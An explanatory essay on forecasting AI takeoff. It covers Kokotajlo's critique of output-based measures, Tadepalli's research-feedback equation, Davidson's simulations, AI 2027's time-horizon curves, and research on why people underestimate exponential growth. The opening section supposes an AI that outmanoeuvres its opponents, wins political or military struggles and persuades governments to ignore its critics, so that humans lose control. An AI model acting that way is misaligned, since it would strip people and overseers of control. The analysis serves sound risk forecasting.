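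Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that both sides focused too much on economic output. AI has to become capable before it can raise growth, and firms then need time to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. The important point for safety is when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, which could happen before growth rises.

He gives several ways this could happen. An AI might learn to win political or military struggles before it could run factories or was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. It might only need to persuade governments to ignore the few researchers who opposed it. Rival powers might also keep their best systems secret, so technology that could raise growth would never reach the market.

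Output could also be misleading in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy for several years. Output might then double over four years before it first doubled within one year, which would meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff even though people had lost control almost at once.

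Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers controlled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on his figures the growth of world output had barely begun to rise above its earlier range. A reader replied that national figures would have shown the change earlier. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his example. World output can lag far behind such a change, but figures for the leading country or industry may lag less.

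Instead of growth, Kokotajlo would watch five features of the run-up:

- whether smaller failures of AI control come first, so that people can learn from them
- whether the leading AI systems differ from one another or are copies of one design
- how widely people worry about the risks
- whether many projects are near the frontier or only a few
- how strange and fast-changing the world has become

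When a reader suggested using the share prices of AI companies, he agreed that they would be a better measure than world output, though still not a great one. Share prices can reflect what investors expect AI to do, while output reflects only what it has already done. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Landymore calls the largest share offering ever. Investors clearly expect profits far above today's, but a high valuation is consistent with either an ordinary profitable industry or an approaching explosion.

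### The equation for AI that does AI research

Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on a race between more researchers and harder problems. Economists describe it with a standard equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes as:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research work, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

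Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research those computers can do. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

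r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research raises efficiency by more than enough to sustain the next one. If r is below 1, growth slows unless someone adds computers or people. The feedback exponent is ε = λ·(1 − 1/r). Ord's result on generation time still rules out a literal infinity if each cycle takes a fixed minimum time.

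Researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025). The last two columns of the table show what each central estimate would imply if AI took over all the research at today's pace, assuming no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year at the start:

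| Estimate and field | r | Range | Implied ε | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 | 3.2 |
| Tadepalli, AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 | 2.3 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
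| Eth and Davidson, several fields | – | 1–4 | – | – |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The time to the first tenfold gain varies only about twofold across the central estimates, from 1.5 years at the highest to 3.2 years at the lowest, where progress slows down. If automation made research ten times faster at the outset, every time in the last column would be a tenth as long. So r determines whether acceleration lasts, but the initial jump in research effort may matter more for the first few years.

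Weak acceleration would also be hard to see. At r = 1.07, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only about 5% of its previous value, compared with 39% at r = 1.89.

### Efficiency and capability

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

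Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to happen without more computers. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that people still have to do hold back progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

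The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table. To estimate the capability ratio, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a ratio of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

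Tadepalli then sampled 200,000 sets of input values from their uncertainty ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the sets. Slow efficiency progress alone prevented an explosion in 37%, slow capability progress alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the width of each input's range.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none. For example, METR's newer estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months would raise the capability ratio to about 4.1 but leave efficiency as the bottleneck. The time-horizon curve, which gets the most public attention, may therefore be little help in predicting whether software progress can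 sustain itself.

Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by up to a factor of ten. The one that measures the right quantity relies on the prices of a small set of openly available models over a short period. The growth model also leaves out the computing power for experiments and for training new systems. A shortage of computing power for either could stop an explosion even if both ratios were above 1.

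### Davidson's simulation and later work

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) simulated a broader process that included growing investment and better chips. In the simulation, an AI system's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up chip design and software research.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's main result, that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it. Clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Davidson's central assumption was that going from 20% to 100% required roughly 10,000 times as much adjusted computing power. Doing that in three years means multiplying computing power by about twenty every year.

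The three-year figure is now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson's later work addresses narrower questions. Eth and Davidson assumed that AI could already do all AI research and asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Davidson and Houlden then studied how far such an acceleration might go. They thought it would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but probably not more than ten years of progress. In 2026 Davidson and other co-authors returned to the wider economy, modelling AI as one sector in a larger feedback loop, and again found that the speed of automation matters.

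### The shrinking doubling times of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI matches the best human programmers by March 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons. In the accelerating version of that forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

That rule gives a hyperbola with ε of about 0.15, and the infinite series of doublings takes ten times as long as the first one. One argument offered for the rule is that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should take less new skill than going from one day to two. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would also have no finite horizon.

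In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal objected that the curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do at the start. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches month-long tasks (167 working hours) after 28 months, and AI that starts with a 15-second horizon reaches them after 36. This sixtyfold difference in starting ability moves the date by only eight months, whereas it would move it by almost 27 months if the doubling time stayed constant.

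Some of the criticism was accepted and led to corrections in parts of the forecast. In late 2025 a model based on the research feedback equation replaced the forecast and put the full automation of coding a few years later.

The table starts all three curves at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and compares them with later measurements:

| 50% time horizon, hours | November 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
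|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 5.3 | about 12 | about 40 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 4.3 | 7.7 | 37 |
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 4.0 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Constant doubling time of 3.6 months | 5.7 | 10 | 39 |

A curve with shrinking doubling times comes close to the latest measurement, but so does one with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. By June 2027 the first will be at about 600 hours and the second at about 220, a gap of less than threefold. The accelerating curve has forecast the level well so far, but the measurements don't yet show that doubling times keep shrinking.

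*AI 2027* also forecast that AI would make a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI. This suggests a speed-up at least as large as the forecast, though METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks rather than algorithmic progress alone.

### Five years, two years and six months before

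The views count down to different events, and most of their authors did not give figures for particular years. In the table, arrows separate what an observer would see five years, two years and six months before each event. Entries without numbers are inferences from the arguments:

| View and event | World output | AI revenue | Speed of AI research | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: output first doubles in a year | Normal or faster → growing over 10% a year → growing over 35% a year | Hundreds of billions of dollars → over $10 trillion → tens of trillions | Somewhat faster → at least doubled → doubling again within months | Steady gains, few large jumps |
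| Yudkowsky: AI that rapidly improves itself | Normal throughout | No particular path | Possibly little change until the last days | Jumps possible at any time, but no clear warning |
| Kokotajlo: people lose control | Possibly normal throughout | Possibly large, from weaker systems | Probably rising, perhaps in secret | Probably accelerating |
| Davidson (2023): AI can do all human work | Normal → rising → rising fast, after a delay | Growing → large → very large | Faster → several times faster → many times faster | AI able to do under 20% of work → well over 20% → nearly all |
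| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve: infinite time horizon | Possibly normal until late | Rising quickly | Faster → several times faster → far faster | Horizon doubling in 6 months → 2.4 months → 18 days |

The research feedback equation has no row because it does not predict output or revenue. An explosion that needed no extra computers could happen inside a few laboratories, and outsiders might see it only in new models, if the companies released them.

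Economic output is least informative five years before a transition, when growth could look normal on every view. Stephen Messer's complaint this year that AI was missing from the GDP numbers is therefore consistent with all of them. Normal growth is hardly any evidence against the events that worry Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, but it is strong evidence against an economic transition of Christiano's kind within two years, because growth should already be above 10% by that point.

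Test results offer a more precise check on the accelerating curve. Each doubling on that curve takes a tenth of the time left before the horizon becomes infinite, so a current doubling time of 3.6 months would put that point about three years away, in late 2029. By late 2027, the doubling time should have fallen to about 2.4 months. If it is still near 3.6 months, steady exponential growth will fit the measurements better.

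## How people and forecasters extrapolate growth

People often judge growth by eye, even though anyone with the data and a calculator can easily check whether a doubling time has fallen from 3.6 months to 2.4. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people judging by eye usually greatly underestimate future growth.

### How badly people underestimate exponential growth

Suppose an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. It grows about 2.7-fold a year, so it should reach 22,026 in 1980. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series like this one by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one of the experiments, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

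Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the error with a simple formula. If the true index is multiplied by e^b each year, people behave as if it were multiplied by:

α·e^(β·b)

Here α is a person's general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the true growth rate they take into account. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw a table and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, someone reading the table would forecast about 400 for 1980, and someone reading the graph about 180. Even linear extrapolation does better, since adding the last year's gain of 93 five more times gives 613.

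Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers have cited it for decades without noticing the flaws. But the bias also appears in later experiments with different designs. Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year, a question that Mother Jones (2009) put to its readers. The answer is 239%. About 90% of participants guessed too low, and at most 15% came within a factor of two. So roughly three-quarters must have answered less than 120%, although adding 5% of the starting value 25 times gives 125%. Experts underestimated less, according to Econlib (2009).

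Seeing more data points can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 students the same rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers. Forecasts from three numbers were about three times as high as forecasts from seven. This is probably because people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same rise is split into more numbers. If so, monthly figures could make fast growth look slower than yearly figures would.

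### Correcting the error during the pandemic

In March 2020, Covid-19 cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with American participants that month, published as *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020).

In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 46%. Participants misjudged even the recent past, which the news had covered heavily.

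The second study gave half the participants a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upward more, though still not enough. In the third study, all participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them made the forecast in three-day steps, each equal to one doubling. Their final forecasts were 173% higher than those of people who forecast day 15 directly.

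In both studies, the people who received help also supported social distancing more. The differences were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. Lammers and colleagues measured opinions right after the exercise, not later behavior. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that a short lesson reduced the bias and raised approval of restrictions.

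### Asking when instead of how much

Simply knowing about the bias may not help. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that participants who were aware of it still made large errors. Changing the question worked much better. Their 459 Swiss students read about a disease with 974 cases that would reach a million in 30 days. Some had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million:

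| How the students read about the growth | Median forecast of cases after 30 days | Share who forecast too few | Median forecast of days to a million | Share who forecast too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "26% a day" | 15,000 | 90% | 30 | 42% |
| "Doubles every 3 days" | 256,000 | 67% | 30 | 21% |

A large error in the number of cases corresponds to a smaller error in days, but this only partly explains why students answered questions about time more accurately. If cases grew to only 15,000 in 30 days, they would take 76 days to reach a million, yet the median student asked about time correctly answered 30. This wasn't just a lucky guess of a round number, because the median answer was also correct, at 80 days, for a slower outbreak that doubled every eight days.

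For anyone worried about a transition, the date a quantity will cross a threshold is usually the more useful forecast. The experiment suggests asking people for that date directly and describing growth by its doubling time.

People also extrapolate growth better when it is presented as a falling series. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 five years later. About a quarter of the students extrapolated these correctly, and most of the others came closer than people given rising series. The worst quarter did no better, and their estimates still reflected only about a fifth of the growth rate. Most growing quantities have a falling counterpart, such as the amount of petrol a dollar buys when prices rise.

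### Do logarithmic axes help?

Experiments conflict on whether logarithmic axes help people extrapolate exponential growth. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so it should be easy to extend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found their linear extrapolations precise and largely unbiased.

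Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Forecasts were more accurate with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one. They were worst when the linear axis ran up to 10,000 cases, because the early rise looked almost flat. A chart would need a range like this if it also had to show a country with a more advanced outbreak.

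Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found the opposite with about 2,000 Americans. They showed one group an ordinary graph of real deaths up to 18 April 2020 and another group a logarithmic graph, then asked both to forecast the total a week later. By their standard, 41% of the ordinary group's forecasts were accurate, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group's, which were too high. Only 41% of the logarithmic group could tell from the graph which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with 84% of the ordinary group.

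Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of the conflict. Hutzler and colleagues briefed their volunteers on logarithmic scales beforehand. Their imaginary epidemics were also still growing by more than 20% a day, while American deaths grew by only about 5% a day in the week that people had to forecast. On a logarithmic axis, that slowdown bends the line, and anyone who extends the earlier, steeper part will forecast too many deaths.

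Reading a graph and extending it are also different skills. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), researchers in Vilnius gave 95 students graphs of three imaginary outbreaks. The ordinary axis was much better than the logarithmic one for reading off values and changes. But when students were asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic axis and 60% with the ordinary one. Computer science students were more confident than language students but did no better at first. Both groups improved after a two-slide lesson, the computer science students more so. On the ordinary axis, the computer science students' average forecast of a value that should have been 640 rose from 414 to 615, and the language students' rose from 282 to 406.

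Extending a straight line on a logarithmic axis underestimates hyperbolic growth, just as extending one on an ordinary axis underestimates exponential growth. In the worked example, this method gave 11 years to the threshold when only five remained. A graph of the doubling time would suit hyperbolic growth better.

### Experts who predicted a levelling-off

Professional forecasters have formulas and do not need to guess by eye, but they can still choose the wrong curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which experts expected a trend to flatten and it kept going. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.)

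Solar power is the best-known example of forecasters underestimating growth. Year after year, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly additions of solar capacity staying roughly level, so that total capacity grew linearly. The world added about 17 gigawatts in 2010, for a total of about 40. At that pace, it would have had about 280 gigawatts by the end of 2024. It actually had about 2,200 and was adding around 600 a year.

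The additions hardly rose in 2012 or 2018, so Astral Codex Ten oversimplifies when it describes them as growing at the same rate every year. A forecaster in either year could have pointed to a real pause. The agency also presents these scenarios as the result of stated policies, not as forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but a weaker one when the same assumption has been wrong in the same direction for more than a decade.

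United Nations forecasters made a similar mistake with birth rates in countries where they kept falling. South Korea is an extreme case, where the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. The forecasters were right that the decline had to slow, since a straight line through those two figures reaches zero in 2034, but they were wrong about when it would. The rate rose slightly in 2024, to 0.75.

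These examples come from a list of failures, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. The UN has also done well by expecting growth to slow. In 1958 it projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within about 3% of the actual number. The hyperbola published two years later gives 6.9 billion.

### Trends that did stop

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, or almost 6% a year. It has risen only once since, to 3,530 km/h in 1976. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would now be about 109,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

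Astral Codex Ten attributes the halt in the speed record to the limits of the last type of engine and to a lack of reasons to pay for a better one. An engineer or an economist could have known these things in 1965, but neither was in the speed record itself. The record also depends on what counts as an aircraft. The official one excludes the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, which flew at about 7,270 km/h in 1967.

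When nobody understands what drives a trend, the post recommends a rule called Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version it uses, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of ending within the next s years:

s/(T + s)

If rapid AI progress began seven years ago, the rule gives a 2/9 chance (22%) that it ends within two years. The result depends on the starting date, and is about 12% counting from AlexNet in 2012 and about 50% counting from the first reasoning models in 2024. The rule also covers any change in a trend's shape, including a change to faster growth, so it gives no reason to prefer an exponential to a hyperbola. For aircraft in 1965, 62 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the rule would have given a 15% chance that the trend would end within 11 years.

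Lindy's Law is still a useful check on forecasts of an immediate slowdown made without a reason. The S-curve fitted to AI time horizons in February 2026 was such a forecast, and the next measurement was above the curve.

### No fire alarm

Expert opinion might provide a warning even if the curves do not. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it won't. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)

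Part of Yudkowsky's argument is about how people behave in groups. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position fear looking foolish more than being wrong about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no signal of AGI to have the same effect.

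He also claims, using historical examples, that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to leading scientists. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought it 90% likely that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but his team produced one three years later.

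But these quotations are famous because they turned out to be wrong. People don't repeat roughly accurate forecasts, such as one made in 1850 that flight was fifty years away. In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and colleagues who called that distant were right.

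A reader of the essay on LessWrong explained the selection problem with a 20-sided die. If someone rolls until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, so a sensible forecast always looks far too long just before the 1 appears.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many such statements should be right. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and an expert says every year that it is more than five years away. The expert will be right about 77% of the time. But if someone collects only the statements made in the five years before a breakthrough, all of them will be wrong.

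Calculating experts' success rate would require collecting their correct statements as well, so the quotations don't show that experts are biased. They do support the narrower point that when experts call a breakthrough distant, this is little evidence about its date if they would say the same whether it was five years away or fifty. The history of nuclear physics suggests that expert opinion can shift before a breakthrough, but late. Many physicists took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously within months of the discovery of fission, when the first one was less than four years away.

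Experts may also hold their dates loosely. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and others, the typical forecast was about 45 years for machines that outperform people at every task and about 120 years for machines that can do every occupation, though the two milestones sound much the same. A reader of the essay suggested that the group asked about occupations had first answered questions about several particular jobs, then placed each harder job later to be consistent.

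Other readers proposed setting an alarm in advance by asking researchers which achievement would alarm them and how much warning it would give. Something similar happened at a 2017 conference, where a panellist was confident that no AI would score 80–90% within two years on the Winograd schemas, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The forecast was correct, but a system scored 90% about six months after the two years ended, so even a correct forecast that something is more than two years away can leave very little time.

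### Forecasts of AI with a score

A forecasting tournament avoids the selection problem because the organisers set the questions in advance and count both successes and failures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, and the rest were mainly specialists in AI and other risks.

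Asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, the median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist said 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on several standard tests. But both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to get cheaper sooner than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

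The specialists' probability was nearly four times as high, so they did better here, but the result badly surprised both groups. The AI questions were not independent tests, though, because one unexpected burst of progress could make all the forecasts too low.

Forecasters who follow AI full-time have also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. In February, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative because a model had reached a horizon of about 12 hours, and made a new guess of over 100 hours (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

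GPT-6 Astra, in use by mid-September, has a horizon of about one working week (40 hours), the top of the January range. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December, about three and a half months later, should reach nearly 80 hours. January's median was therefore far too low, and February's correction may turn out to be somewhat too high.

Cotra had chosen the right kind of curve in January but too slow a rate. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extrapolating that rate gave just under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real. With a doubling time of 3.6 months from the start, the same calculation would have given about 65 hours. Models released since 2023 already showed the faster rate, but so few models supported it that it was reasonable to give weight to the longer record.

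Cotra also put the chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, writing that no solid trend could rule it out any longer. This will almost certainly not happen, since less than four weeks remain and in November METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed tests they reviewed useful. But an outcome with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so this one result will be very weak evidence about whether 10% was right.
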